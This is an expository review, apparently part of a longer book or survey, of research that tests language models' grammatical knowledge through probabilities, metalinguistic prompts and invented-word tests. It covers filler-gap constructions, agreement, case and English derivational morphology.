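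Georgian nouns take endings that mark their role, and the subject's ending depends on the tense of the verb. In "Father builds a house", "father" has the nominative form *mama*. In "Father built a house" it has the ergative form *mamam*, and in "Father has built a house" the dative form *mamas*. In *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models on Georgian Case Alignment*, Gallagher and Heyer (2026) counted 11,438 nominatives, 10,034 datives and only 475 ergatives in a collection of annotated Georgian sentences. They then built 370 tests in which a model must choose among the three forms of a noun.

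Guessing would score 33%. Five models that can read the whole sentence before choosing the noun averaged 88.6% where the nominative was correct, 48.8% for the dative and 24.4% for the ergative. When the models in the study missed an ergative, they chose the nominative about three-quarters of the time. A low score like this may reflect a real gap in knowledge, which is how Gallagher and Heyer treat it, but a model that had learned the rule weakly could make the same errors when the competing form is 24 times as common.

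The largest model they tested, a Georgian version of mGPT with 1.3 billion parameters, got 84% of the ergative subjects right and 100% of the nominative subjects in sentences that also have an object. A model that always preferred one form could not do well on both. The test sentences come from a public collection, so the model may have seen some of them in training, but its score still shows that a model that is very small by current standards can often get a rare form right.

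### Sentences with two gaps

*Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2024) tests a much harder rule than agreement. In "I know who you talked with yesterday", the word "who" stands for the missing object of "with". Linguists call "who" the filler and the empty place the gap. Normally each needs the other, so "*I know who you talked with Mary yesterday" is wrong because it has no gap, and "*I know that you talked with yesterday" is wrong because it has no filler.

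Some phrases don't allow a gap inside them, and the subject of a clause is usually one. Here is an example, with the gap marked for the reader:

*I know who John's talking to (gap) is going to annoy you soon.

"John's talking to" is meant as a noun phrase, like "John's friendship with". The sentence improves if the object of "annoy" is missing too:

I know who John's talking to (gap) is going to annoy (gap) soon.

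It now means that John's talking to someone will annoy that person. Linguists call the first gap parasitic because it depends on the second. Something similar happens with "and". "I know who John met recently and is going to annoy soon" is grammatical and has a gap in each half, but "*I know who John met recently and is going to annoy you soon" is ungrammatical because it has a gap only in the first. Linguists call this pattern across-the-board movement because the filler has to be missing from both halves.

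A learner that had picked up only the simpler pattern "one filler, one gap" would predict no second gap here, so it would continue "annoy" with "you". The full rule requires "soon". Lan and colleagues compared the probabilities of these two continuations in 8,064 sets of sentences with parasitic gaps and 6,624 with across-the-board movement. They tested seven models, ranging from networks trained on child-directed speech to GPT-3. GPT-3 gave the correct continuation the higher probability in 40.9% of the parasitic-gap sets and 71.6% of the across-the-board sets. No other model exceeded 18.1% on parasitic gaps or 30.1% on across-the-board movement.

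"You" is a very common word, however, and a model might prefer it after "annoy" whatever came before. Lan and colleagues therefore also measured whether replacing "that" with "who" moves the preference in the right direction, much as one would change the number of a subject. Pistotti, Brown and Witbrock (2025), in *Exploring Gaps in the APS*, give the surprisals for one of the items, "I know who Bob's talking to is about to bother soon", and its variants:

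| | "you" (bits) | "soon" (bits) | "you" minus "soon" |
|---|---|---|---|
| With "who" | 4.14 | 22.98 | −18.84 |
| With "that" | 5.77 | 23.34 | −17.57 |

The model passes the direct test if the top figure in the last column is positive, and the second test if that figure is higher than the one below it. Here it fails both. "Who" makes "soon" less surprising by only 0.36 bits, but "you" by 1.63 bits. Across all the parasitic-gap items, GPT-2 passed the direct test 5.6% of the time and the second test 68.8% of the time. On the second test, Lan and colleagues found only the scores of GPT-3 and GPT-j convincingly high. GPT-j was trained on 402 billion tokens.

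In *Evaluating The Impact of Stimulus Quality in Investigations of LLM Language Performance*, Pistotti and colleagues (2025) criticize the test sentences because "John's talking to" can also mean "John is talking to". Some speakers could then take "who John's talking to" as "the person John is talking to", which would make "is going to annoy you soon" a reasonable continuation. The criticism is fair, but removing the ambiguous items raised GPT-2's direct score only from 5.6% to 7.0%. On ten newly written items, such as "I know who the story about is likely to amuse soon", it scored 60%. The new items also replaced "you" with names like "Anna", which are far less common, so the wrong answer lost much of its advantage. On a later set of 33 items, GPT-2 passed the direct test 51.5% of the time, which is no better than chance, and the second test 87.9% of the time.

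With the larger set, Pistotti and colleagues also kept the critical words fixed and changed only "that" to "who". This change made the words after a missing object less surprising to GPT-2, and an object that was present more surprising, whether or not the sentence had an earlier gap. They call this robust knowledge of how fillers and gaps work, but a model would do the same if it had learned only that "who" makes something likely to be missing later. One of the four comparisons counts against the "one filler, one gap" pattern, because "who" made a present object 1.32 bits more surprising even after a first gap. However, a model that did not detect the first gap would also behave this way.

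### Retraining on more examples

Lan and colleagues tested whether the smaller models failed because they were poor learners or because their training text had too few examples. They retrained a network on Wikipedia with 200 extra sentences, about 2,000 words in a collection of 90 million. On the second test, its score rose from 56.7% to 97.2% for across-the-board movement and from 14.4% to 65.5% for parasitic gaps. The direct scores stayed low, at 35.8% and 5.3%.

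They take this as tentative support for the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. It holds that children come to know things about grammar that an unbiased learner could not have learned from the language they hear, so they must be born with some relevant bias. If a network succeeds once the text is enriched, the original text was probably too poor to learn the rule from.

However, the extra sentences closely resembled the test sentences. They included "I know who John's friendship with will annoy soon", and the test included "I know who John's talking to is about to bother soon". Half of the design had "who" and a gap, and the other half had "that" and no gap, the same contrast that the second test measures. The network could have learned to expect "soon" after "who" and "you" after "that". Lan and colleagues acknowledge that a network with only this simple association would pass. *Filling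 in the Mechanisms* (2026) describes a 2024 follow-up that used the same method with other constructions. Adding examples of one construction did not help recurrent networks with the others. It should have helped if the networks had a general rule about fillers and gaps.

In *Bigger is not always better*, Wilcox, Hu and colleagues (2025) note that American children hear fewer than 100 million words by the start of adolescence, while Llama 3 learned from about 15 trillion tokens. Llama 3's success with two gaps would therefore not show that a child could learn the construction without an innate bias. Conversely, the failure of a network trained on Wikipedia is weak evidence about what a model trained on far more text knows.

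Later models seem to handle these sentences better. Johnsen (2025), in *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models*, asked GPT-4 to rate sentences from 1 to 5, and its ratings matched the expected ones for 83% of the English across-the-board items but only 29% of the Norwegian ones. It also scored 100% on English parasitic gaps, but that result is hard to interpret because the paper first lists "Which organization did you donate money to because you believed in it?" as ungrammatical and later describes such sentences as generally well formed.

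### Errors by people and by models

People also make errors on conflict sentences. In the classic demonstration, *Broken Agreement* (1991), Kathryn Bock and Carol Miller had participants listen to the beginning of a sentence, such as "The key to the cabinets", then repeat and complete it. Some continued with a plural verb. People make agreement errors much more often when the attractor is plural than when it is singular. Linzen and colleagues found only a slight difference of this kind in their main network, so even when a model and a person make errors at similar rates, the causes may differ.

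Lan and colleagues apply Katzir's distinction here, treating people's mistakes as performance errors and a network's as faulty knowledge. Supporting that contrast requires testing both under the same conditions. Lasri, Seminck and colleagues gave the same items to BERT and to people in *Subject Verb Agreement Error Patterns in Meaningless Sentences* (2022). Both made more errors on nonsense than on sensible sentences, especially when there was an attractor, and the effect was larger for BERT. Some loss of accuracy on nonsense is therefore compatible with knowing the rule, unless we say that English speakers don't know it. But BERT relied on familiar words more than people did.

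Researchers dispute how well models handle nested sentences, and the results depend heavily on the test conditions. In *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?* (2022), Yair Lakretz and colleagues tested eight transformers on sentences with one clause inside another. In "The keys that the man holds are old", the inner verb "holds" has to agree with "man". The models were almost perfect on sentences like this, but their accuracy on the inner verb fell below chance when three words were added, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are old". Italian speakers had done better in an earlier experiment, and the researchers concluded from the comparison that grammatical processing in transformers is brittle.

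Andrew Lampinen replied in *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?* (2024) that the comparison was unfair because the people had received instructions and practice, while the models had received only the test sentences. When Lampinen put a short prompt with examples before each sentence, large models did better than the people had, and they also handled deeper nesting than anyone had tested with people. Lampinen also reanalysed the human data and found that the participants may have done no better than chance when they first saw the hardest sentences.

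Lampinen's objection is convincing about the comparison, but it leaves open what the prompt did. The model's parameters were the same with and without the prompt, so failure without it can't show that the parameters lacked the necessary information. But the model might have learned something about these sentences from the examples, not just what kind of text to expect. The same doubt applies to people who improve with practice.

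The pattern of errors distinguishes a missing rule from an unreliable one. A person may get a sentence wrong on Monday and right on Tuesday, but a base model calculates the same probabilities each time it is given the same text. A model's use of a rule is therefore unreliable if its answers change with things the rule doesn't mention, such as the choice of verb or the number of words between the subject and the verb. Changing the subject from singular to plural should have no consistent effect on the verb if the model lacks the rule, but if the rule is present and weak, the change should raise the probability of the plural verb in nearly every sentence, including those where the singular verb remains more likely.

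Some agreement errors may also begin with mistaking a verb for a noun. Linzen and colleagues found that their network predicted a plural verb after "The ship that the player drives", which contains no plural noun. They suggest that the network read "drives" as a plural noun, as in "long drives". If so, it treated a verb as an attractor, and the agreement error came at least partly from that confusion.

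## Asking a model whether a sentence is correct

Linguists usually find out whether a sentence is grammatical by asking someone who speaks the language, and anyone can ask a chatbot the same question. A question about language, such as "Is this sentence grammatical?", is called a metalinguistic prompt. Researchers can use these prompts with commercial models whose makers don't release probabilities, and can get a verdict on a single sentence, which a string probability doesn't provide. But grammar alone isn't enough to answer the question, because the model must also interpret the word "grammatical" correctly and judge the sentence instead of continuing it. A strong bias toward "yes" would also make its answers unreliable, however well it had learned the grammar.

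*Prompt-based methods may underestimate large language models' linguistic generalizations* (Hu and Levy, 2023) illustrates the difference between measuring a model's predictions and asking about them. A researcher can give a model the words "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of "is" and "are" as the next word. The researcher can also quote the same words, ask which word is most likely to come next, and compare the probabilities of "is" and "are" as answers. A model that interpreted the question correctly and reported its own predictions perfectly would produce the same probabilities both times, but a real model may not.

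### A dispute over eighty sentences

Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, asked three OpenAI models whether each of 80 English sentences, half of them ungrammatical, was grammatically correct. The models were two versions of GPT-3, which the researchers call davinci2 and davinci3, and ChatGPT as of February 2023. The researchers asked each model each question ten times, collecting 2,400 answers in total. Several of the eight sentence types came from research on grammatical illusions, which are sentences that many people accept although they break a rule. One example is "*Last month more couples had their second child than Sandra's sister did", which compares a number of couples with one woman.

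The models were right 57% of the time, and about three-quarters of their answers were "yes". The table's first two columns give the reported percentages for each model. The other two can be calculated from these because exactly half of the sentences were grammatical.

| | Correct answers | "Yes" answers | "Yes" to grammatical sentences | "Yes" to ungrammatical sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci2 | 59.0 | 60.0 | 69.0 | 51.0 |
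| davinci3 | 55.6 | 89.1 | 94.7 | 83.5 |
| ChatGPT | 57.0 | 75.0 | 82.0 | 68.0 |

Davinci3 scored very high on the grammatical sentences, but it also accepted most of the ungrammatical ones. A model that always answered "yes" would score 50% overall. All three models answered "yes" more often to grammatical sentences than to ungrammatical ones, so their answers contained a little information about grammar.

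Eighty English speakers who judged the same sentences did about as well as the models on the grammatical ones and far better on the ungrammatical ones. With repetition, the speakers' answers became more accurate and consistent, while the models often changed their answers and did not improve. Dentella and colleagues argue that anyone who has learned a rule should apply it consistently, so they count this instability as evidence that the models have not learned the rules.

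The instability is weaker evidence than the errors. At their default settings, these programs pick their answers partly at random. If a model answers "yes" with a probability of 0.75 each time, two successive answers will differ 37.5% of the time, even though the model hasn't changed. The changing answers show that the model didn't strongly favour either answer. But randomness doesn't explain the low accuracy. When the researchers counted only each model's most frequent answer to each sentence, the share of "yes" answers rose to 85%.

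The models rejected ungrammatical sentences more often than chance on only one sentence type, agreement with attractors. Dentella and colleagues suggest that the models could match the verb to a noun that made sense with it, without using sentence structure, but they did not test this explanation.

Hu and Levy had already found reasons to distrust such questions. They compared direct probabilities with three styles of prompt in six models, including davinci2 and davinci3, and used 735 minimal pairs to test grammar. Direct probabilities nearly always gave the better score. Answers to the prompts had a correlation of between 0.63 and 0.79 with the direct measurements when the prompt asked for the next word, but only 0.20 when it asked whether a sentence was good English. Hu and Levy concluded that a wrong answer to a metalinguistic prompt cannot show that a model lacks the relevant grammatical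 knowledge.

Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, returned to the 80 disputed sentences. They paired each with a sentence that differed only in the relevant piece of grammar and compared the probabilities of the two. Davinci2 and davinci3 gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in all or nearly all of the pairs, except those with clauses nested inside clauses, on which people had scored only 47.1%. The differences in surprisal also correlated with which sentences people accepted (−0.74 for davinci2 and −0.67 for davinci3).

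Hu and colleagues also criticised the answer key for counting sentences like "The paranoid foreman presumably saved themselves" as ungrammatical, since some English speakers use "themselves" for one person. The answer key also marked sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as wrong, but participants accepted 43% of them. Another criticism was that people had chosen between "correct" and "not correct", while the models had received an open-ended question. When the models received the people's instructions, the preference for "yes" disappeared in davinci3 but not in davinci2, and both still scored near chance. Two newer models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, did better than the people.

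The result for davinci3 is the most informative. Its preference for "yes" depended on how the question was worded, but its answers were still inaccurate without that preference. Yet in most pairs, it gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability. The model evidently had information that distinguished the sentences but could not use it to answer the question.

Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, answer with two objections described earlier, that people can judge a sentence without comparing it to another and that probability has no threshold for grammaticality. The threshold objection fails, but they are right that the reanalysis treats models and people differently. Showing people both sentences, as was done for BLiMP, would also make the comparison fair. Each side has shown something narrower than its title suggests. The models of 2022 and early 2023 could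 not judge sentences as people do, but this was poor evidence about the grammar they used when producing text. *Language Models as Models of Language* similarly says that the negative results need strong qualification.

### Later models and the preference for one answer

Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2024), in *Language in vivo vs. in silico*, gave 40 of the sentences to ChatGPT-4 in September 2023. It was right 80% of the time, compared with 76% for people. It accepted 93.5% of the grammatical sentences, which implies that it rejected about two-thirds of the ungrammatical ones. It changed its answers between repetitions slightly more often than people did (12.5% versus 9.6%). Dentella and colleagues still conclude that models are not sensitive to grammar in the way that people are, and they note that ChatGPT-4 may have seen the test sentences, which were already online. Both points are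 reasonable, but critics could no longer cite near-chance accuracy as evidence against models.

*A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements* (2026) reports that some reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, come close to idealised judgements of grammar. An earlier version of the paper found that GPT-4o could agree with either ordinary speakers or experts, depending on how the prompt framed the question. A model that disagrees with the answer key may therefore only be applying a different sense of "grammatical".

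*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), which tests logic rather than grammar, finds that some current models still strongly favour "yes" and others "no". To expose this, the paper uses the lower of a model's accuracies on questions whose correct answer is "yes" and questions whose correct answer is "no", instead of their average. By that measure, davinci3's 55.6% on the grammar questions would fall to 16.5%, its accuracy on ungrammatical sentences.

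Researchers can often correct for a model's general preference for one answer. In this invented example, a model gives "yes" odds of 9 to 1 for a grammatical sentence and 3 to 1 for an ungrammatical one, so its answer to both is "yes". When the prompt contains no sentence, the odds of "yes" are 5 to 1, which measures the general preference. Dividing each sentence's odds by 5 gives 1.8 to 1 for the grammatical sentence and 0.6 to 1 for the ungrammatical one, so the corrected answers are "yes" and "no". The original odds already distinguished the two sentences, although a chatbot user would have seen only the identical answers.

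### Whether a model's answers report its own grammar

Linguists rely on people's judgements because they assume that a speaker who calls a sentence odd is reporting how the sentence strikes them. This is a form of introspection. A model could give the same answer without it, for instance by drawing on what grammar books say. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, designed a test to tell these possibilities apart. They used 21 models with between 1.5 and 405 billion parameters, 1,048 minimal pairs and eight ways of asking about them. For each pair of sentences S₁ and S₂, they calculated a model's direct preference:

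direct preference = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

They also calculated the model's preference as the difference between the log probabilities of the answer for S₁ and the answer for S₂. When a question showed both sentences, they asked it in both orders and averaged the results.

A model's answers can predict its own probabilities better than they predict another model's, even without introspection. Suppose that model A's answers have a correlation of 0.20 with its own preferences and 0.10 with model B's. If B learned from different text, its preferences will differ from A's, and whatever A learned from its own training text will fit A's preferences better.

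A fairer comparison is between models that differ only in the random numbers used to start their training, as some in the study did. These models have very similar preferences, but neither can access the other's calculations. If a model can inspect its own state, its answers should fit its own preferences better than they fit the other model's. If they fit both equally well, they probably come from something both models learned.

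Song and colleagues found that a model's answers did not predict its own probabilities significantly better than they predicted those of a near-identical copy. Even within a single model, the correlation between answers and probabilities never exceeded 0.25. The main analysis covered the 294 pairs on which at least 5% of the models disagreed, since very easy pairs could not reveal a difference. The result was the same for the largest models alone.

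This was not because the models misunderstood the questions. Most were accurate by both measures, but they often got different pairs wrong. The researchers measured this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If each method is right on 85% of pairs and their errors are unrelated, they will agree on 74.5% of pairs by chance. The reported kappa of about 0.25 would then correspond to 81% agreement, which is not much higher. Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters generally did better when scored by probability, and larger ones did better when asked.

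One objection is that the question was about grammaticality, which is not the same as probability. Even a model with perfect insight into its own grammar need not reproduce differences in probability, because these also depend on word frequency. Song and colleagues largely avoided this problem in a second experiment, where they asked models which of two words better continued a text. They used ordinary text, grammatical nonsense and random strings of words, and again found no sign of introspection. Felix Binder and colleagues had reported that models could predict their own behaviour better than other models could, but they had first trained the models to do so, and they did not control for how similar the models were. A negative result cannot exclude introspection in larger commercial models, but it does mean that researchers can't assume a model's verdict on a sentence reflects the process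 by which it would have written one.

### Probabilities and answers in other languages

*Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (Chen and Jumelet, 2026) compared the two measures on agreement in 101 languages, using the MultiBLiMP benchmark. The prompt asked models to answer "1" or "2" to indicate which of two sentences was correct. The table shows the percentage of correct choices, averaged over the languages, for the largest post-trained model of each family.

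| | By probability | When asked |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 79.2 | 57.3 |
| TinyAya 3.35B | 74.6 | 54.8 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 78.1 | 68.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 79.5 | 74.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 82.4 | 80.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 76.1 | 82.3 |

Chen and Jumelet call the difference between the columns the "inarticulate gap". It is large for Llama 3, small for Qwen 3.5 and reversed for Gemma 4. It appears mainly in languages with plenty of text online. In the languages with the least text, these models average only 62.5% when scored by probability, so they have little knowledge that questioning them could fail to reveal.

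Gemma 4 scores higher when asked than by probability because post-training made its probabilities worse, so the gap may not mean that it recognises correct agreement better than it can use it. Its base model scored 85.6% by probability and 84.4% when asked. Post-training lowered the first score by more than nine points and the second by about two. For example, the post-trained model gives "*Many details remains to be worked out" a higher probability than the version with "remain", although the base model had this right. Probabilities from a post-trained model are therefore not a neutral record of its grammar either. Adding a sentence that names the language, in that language, raised the average score by probability from 78.3% to 80.6%.

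A model's answer can also depend on the order of the sentences. In *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models*, Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych (2026) gave 19 models 1,444 Ukrainian minimal pairs, with the sentences labelled A and B, and then asked again with the sentences swapped. Ten of the models nearly always picked the same letter, so they chose the same sentence both times in fewer than 5% of pairs. Every base model chose the same sentence both times in fewer than 20% of pairs.

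Babarytskyi and colleagues conclude that the accuracy of such a model measures its preference for a position, not its grammar. This is true if each question appears in only one order, but it seems too strong for their own scores, which average the two orders. Suppose a model's preference for answer A adds 3 units of log probability to that answer, and its preference for the correct sentence adds 0.5 to the correct answer. The correct answer's margin is then 3 + 0.5 = 3.5 when it is A, and −3 + 0.5 = −2.5 when it is B. The model answers "A" both times, but the average margin is 0.5 in favour of the correct sentence, because the preference for A cancels out. The base version of Gemma 3 12B chose the same sentence in both orders in only 19% of pairs, but its averaged score was 84.6%, higher than the 80.1% it scored by probability. Its answers contained a good deal of information about grammar,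 although a person who asked each question once would mostly have seen a preference for one letter.

Four models chose the same sentence by both measures in more than 60% of pairs. Three of them showed no significant difference between the two measures, and the fourth, Gemma 3 4B, did slightly better by probability. The gap between using grammar and answering questions about it therefore doesn't appear in every model, and it can be small when it does.

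These 2026 studies tested only models whose probabilities are available, the largest of which had 35 billion parameters. Chen and Jumelet also switched off reasoning in models that offered it. The studies' results are weak evidence of how well today's strongest commercial models judge sentences, especially when those models can reason before answering.

### Stating a rule without applying it

The Ukrainian study also contains a clear case of the opposite gap. In standard Ukrainian, a name takes a special form, the vocative, when the speaker is addressing that person, so "Oleh" becomes "Olezhe". On average, the models gave the ordinary form a higher probability in about 85% of the pairs that tested this. Lapa, a post-trained model adapted to Ukrainian, did so in about 127 of the 300 pairs. But when asked, it was right on 98.6% of all the pairs in the study. That leaves only about 20 errors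 in total, so on more than 100 pairs Lapa identified the vocative as correct but gave the other form a higher probability. The two results can be consistent, because the question was about the official standard, whereas probabilities also reflect how people write. Similarly, an English speaker may know when to use "whom" but rarely use it.

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that a similar gap is widespread and more serious. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then to recognise, produce and edit examples of them. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to write lines that followed it, and then correctly said that its lines did not rhyme.

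The test is based on the argument that exams designed for people may not work for models. An interpretation of a concept is a way of labeling every possible example as valid or invalid. A set of questions is a "keystone" if every person who answers all of them correctly has the right interpretation. People misunderstand concepts in only a few typical ways, so a short exam can rule those out. A model may misunderstand a concept in ways that no person would, and could then pass the exam with the wrong interpretation. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages said to have impressed Catherine the Great.

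The models defined concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, it still failed 40% of the tasks that required producing an example and 40% of the editing tasks. When asked to recognise examples, the models answered wrongly about 27.5% of the time. The reported failure rate for this task is 55% because it uses a scale where guessing counts as 100%.

None of the concepts came from grammar, and all the models are now old, so these rates are not firm evidence about agreement in current models. The method also assumes that a person who can define a concept can apply it. This is doubtful for some of the concepts, since many people who can define a Shakespearean sonnet could not write one. People also break grammar rules that they can recite, so even for humans, a correct definition of agreement would be poor evidence of the ability to apply it.

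A better test of explicit knowledge is to have the model produce an analysis it could not have copied from a textbook. Beguš, Dąbkowski and Rhodes (2023) set such tasks in *Large Linguistic Models*, and a 2025 version of the paper compares GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's reasoning model o1. The models had to draw tree diagrams, which show how words group into phrases. In a correct tree for "The keys to the cabinet are rusty", "to the cabinet" would be inside the phrase headed by "keys". The models also had to tell apart the two readings of ambiguous sentences and work out the sound rules in sets of invented words. Beguš and colleagues report that o1 did far better than the other three, and speculate that this is because it reasons in steps before answering, as a linguist would.

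Drawing a correct syntax tree for a sentence is much stronger evidence of explicit knowledge than reciting a rule, because the model has to apply general principles to a particular case. But a person can learn to draw trees for a language they speak badly, so drawing a correct one does not show that the model uses the same structure when it chooses between "is" and "are".

### What answers show about knowing a rule

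Judging sentences is a kind of behaviour, so correct answers can show that a model's judgements conform to a rule. The choice of sentences matters as much here as in tests that use probabilities, because a shortcut can also produce correct judgements. A model whose judgements conform to a rule may still break the rule when it writes, as Lapa's treatment of the vocative shows.

A model's answers would be good evidence of tacit knowledge if they depended on the same internal mechanism as the verbs it writes, but Song and colleagues' results give no reason to assume that they do. One could test this by altering an internal state that makes a model write "are" after a plural subject, then checking whether the model also begins to accept "*The keys is rusty". The result would show whether its judgements and its writing depend on the same state.

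Repeating that verbs agree with their subjects is weak evidence that a model explicitly knows the rule, since many grammar books state it. The model should also be able to find the subject of an unfamiliar sentence, use the rule to explain which verb is correct, and give the same answer when the order of the sentences being compared is swapped.

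## Invented words and unfamiliar languages

In *The Child's Learning of English Morphology*, Berko (1958) tested what children know about English word endings. She showed them a drawing of a birdlike animal and told them it was a wug, then showed them two of the animals and asked them to finish the sentence "There are two ...". A child who knows that the plural of "witch" is "witches" may have memorised it, but a child who gave "gutches" as the plural of "gutch", a word Berko had made up, must have worked it out. Linguists now call this kind of test a wug test.

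Nearly all of the first-graders said "wugs" (97%) and "glasses" (99%), but only 39% said "tasses" for more than one "tass", even though "tass" takes the same plural ending as "glass". If Berko had tested only real words, she would have credited almost every first-grader with a rule for this ending, when most had apparently learned "glasses" as a separate item.

Testing with an invented word rules out recall of that word, but not analogy. A child who knows "bug" and "bugs" could produce "wugs" by copying a similar word, without any general rule about nouns. Language models can do the same, and they can also draw on the tokens that make up the invented word, which were usually common in their training text. Researchers can avoid familiar tokens by changing the model's internal representation of a token, as one wug test did in 2026, but most make up new spellings. They can't use "wug" itself,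 because linguists have written about wugs for decades and models have probably seen the word.

### Rule and analogy in GPT-J

To tell a rule from an analogy, researchers need a pattern in which similar words behave differently. In *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models*, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) used the way English turns adjectives into nouns, as in "available" to "availability" and "selfish" to "selfishness". Adjectives in "-able" mostly take "-ity" and those in "-ish" take "-ness", but adjectives in "-ive" and "-ous" vary. The researchers tested GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, because its training text is public and they could check that the text contained none of their invented words.

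A program generated 50 adjectives with each of the four endings, including "tegornable", "friquish", "cormasive" and "momogorous". For each adjective, Hofmann and colleagues compared the probabilities GPT-J gave to the two possible nouns, using twelve different prompts. They then had two much simpler programs, which had learned from the adjectives and nouns in GPT-J's training text, make the same choices.

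One of them, the Minimal Generalization Learner, finds what pairs such as "sensitive" and "sensitivity" have in common and forms increasingly general rules, such as "add '-ity' after '-tive'". Each rule has a reliability score, based on the share of matching words that follow it and adjusted for how many such words there are. Given a new adjective, the program applies the most reliable rule that fits.

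The other program, the Generalized Context Model, has no rules. It stores every adjective with its noun and compares the new adjective with all of them. In simplified form, it calculates a total for each ending and picks the larger:

support for an ending = Σ n(w) × similarity(new adjective, w)

The sum runs over the stored adjectives w that take the ending. A few close matches can outweigh many less similar words. The researchers tried two versions of n(w). In one, each word counts once, and in the other, it counts as many times as it occurs in the training text. They also ran the rule program both ways.

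For the invented adjective "pepulative", the rule program applies its rule for "-tive" and chooses "pepulativity". The analogy program also chooses "-ity" if it counts each word once, because 88 nouns from adjectives in "-lative" end in "-ity" and only 27 end in "-ness". If it counts every occurrence, it chooses "pepulativeness", as GPT-J does, because frequent nouns from similar adjectives then have more influence. For example, "manipulative" is a very close match for "pepulative", and "manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times in the training text, against 26 for "manipulativity".

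The table shows how often each program's choice matched GPT-J's, in per cent.

| Adjective ending | Rules, each word once | Rules, each occurrence | Analogy, each word once | Analogy, each occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -able | 89.3 | 89.3 | 89.3 | 89.3 |
| -ish | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| -ive | 65.8 | 66.2 | 62.2 | 68.8 |
| -ous | 65.7 | 61.3 | 61.0 | 70.3 |

All the programs make the same choices for adjectives with the two regular endings, so these adjectives can't show which method GPT-J resembles. For the two variable endings, the program that best matches GPT-J works by analogy and counts every occurrence of a word. Hofmann and colleagues say their findings refute the hypothesis that GPT-J forms these nouns by rules.

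The table alone doesn't support such a strong conclusion. With 50 adjectives per ending, the winner beats the better rule program by about one adjective for "-ive", which is not statistically significant, and by about two for "-ous". The winner also disagrees with GPT-J on about three in ten adjectives. When each word counts only once, analogy does worse than both versions of the rule program.

The evidence from real words is stronger. The researchers collected adjectives for which only one of the two nouns occurs in the training text, and measured GPT-J's confidence in that noun:

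confidence = log P(noun in the training text) − log P(the other noun)

GPT-J was more confident about common nouns than rare ones for all ten adjective endings tested, with every prompt. In traditional theories of grammar, speakers who have a rule build regular forms when they need them and don't store the results. If GPT-J worked this way, its confidence in a noun ending in "-lessness" should not depend on whether the noun occurs five times in the training text or 500 times. The effect of frequency was smallest for endings like "-less", where nearly all similar words take the same noun ending. An analogy program would show this pattern too, because the similar words already determine the choice.

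This is good evidence that GPT-J stores many regular nouns, but GPT-J could also have a rule. A model can have a rule and still favour common forms, as Wei and colleagues concluded about BERT's verb agreement.

Two of GPT-J's errors fit analogy better than a rule. With one of the twelve prompts, it preferred "turgeishity" and "prienishity", although its training text contains no noun ending in "-ishity". In their 2024 preprint, Hofmann and colleagues attribute this to the influence of earlier parts of the word, which should have no bearing on the choice. But these are two errors in 600 choices.

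The study also compared the models with 22 English speakers. Analogy with each word counted once best matched the speakers' majority choice, agreeing on 76% of the "-ive" adjectives and 64% of the "-ous" ones. GPT-J agreed on 63% and 50%, and GPT-4 on 44% and 40%. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that people generalise over the different words they know, whereas the models give too much weight to how often each word occurs. Janet Pierrehumbert, one of the researchers, told Ravindran (2025), in *Q&As with Janet B. Pierrehumbert*, that this failure probably contributes to the models' need for so much training text.

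The comparison with people is shaky, however, because the speakers hardly agreed. The preprint reports agreement of 0.10 for "-ive" and 0.05 for "-ous", where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The majority was often slim, so a model that chose differently had not clearly made a mistake. GPT-4's probabilities were also unavailable, so it had to answer a direct question, and a model's answers can differ from its predictions.

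### Whether analogy counts as lacking a rule

If GPT-J chooses between "-ity" and "-ness" by analogy, then for adjectives in "-ive" and "-ous" it may not lack anything that English speakers have. Hofmann and colleagues cite earlier research that explains people's choices between these noun endings entirely by analogy, so a model that followed a strict rule would be less like a speaker.

For regular patterns, the answer depends on what it means to know a rule. The analogy program follows the rule that "-ish" takes "-ness", because all 1,502 of its stored examples do. It doesn't have tacit knowledge of the rule in Davies's sense, because no single state is responsible for all the cases. If a programmer deleted "manipulative" from its memory, its answer for "pepulative" might change, but its answer for "friquish" would not. Deleting the rule for "-ish" from the rule program would affect every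 adjective with that ending.

Hofmann and colleagues say that rules and analogy make the same predictions for regular patterns such as subject-verb agreement, so a model's consistent agreement is not evidence of a rule. But the predictions match only if the analogy compares subjects with subjects. Their program compares words by their form. A similar program that compared whole sentences by their wording might complete "The wugs near the cabinet" by copying "The bug near the cabinet is", and get the verb wrong. A program that could compare the subjects and ignore the cabinet would already represent phrases and their roles, which is most of what the agreement rule requires. So even if GPT-J forms nouns purely by analogy, that is little evidence about whether it has a structural rule for verbs.

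### Long words in Turkish and Finnish

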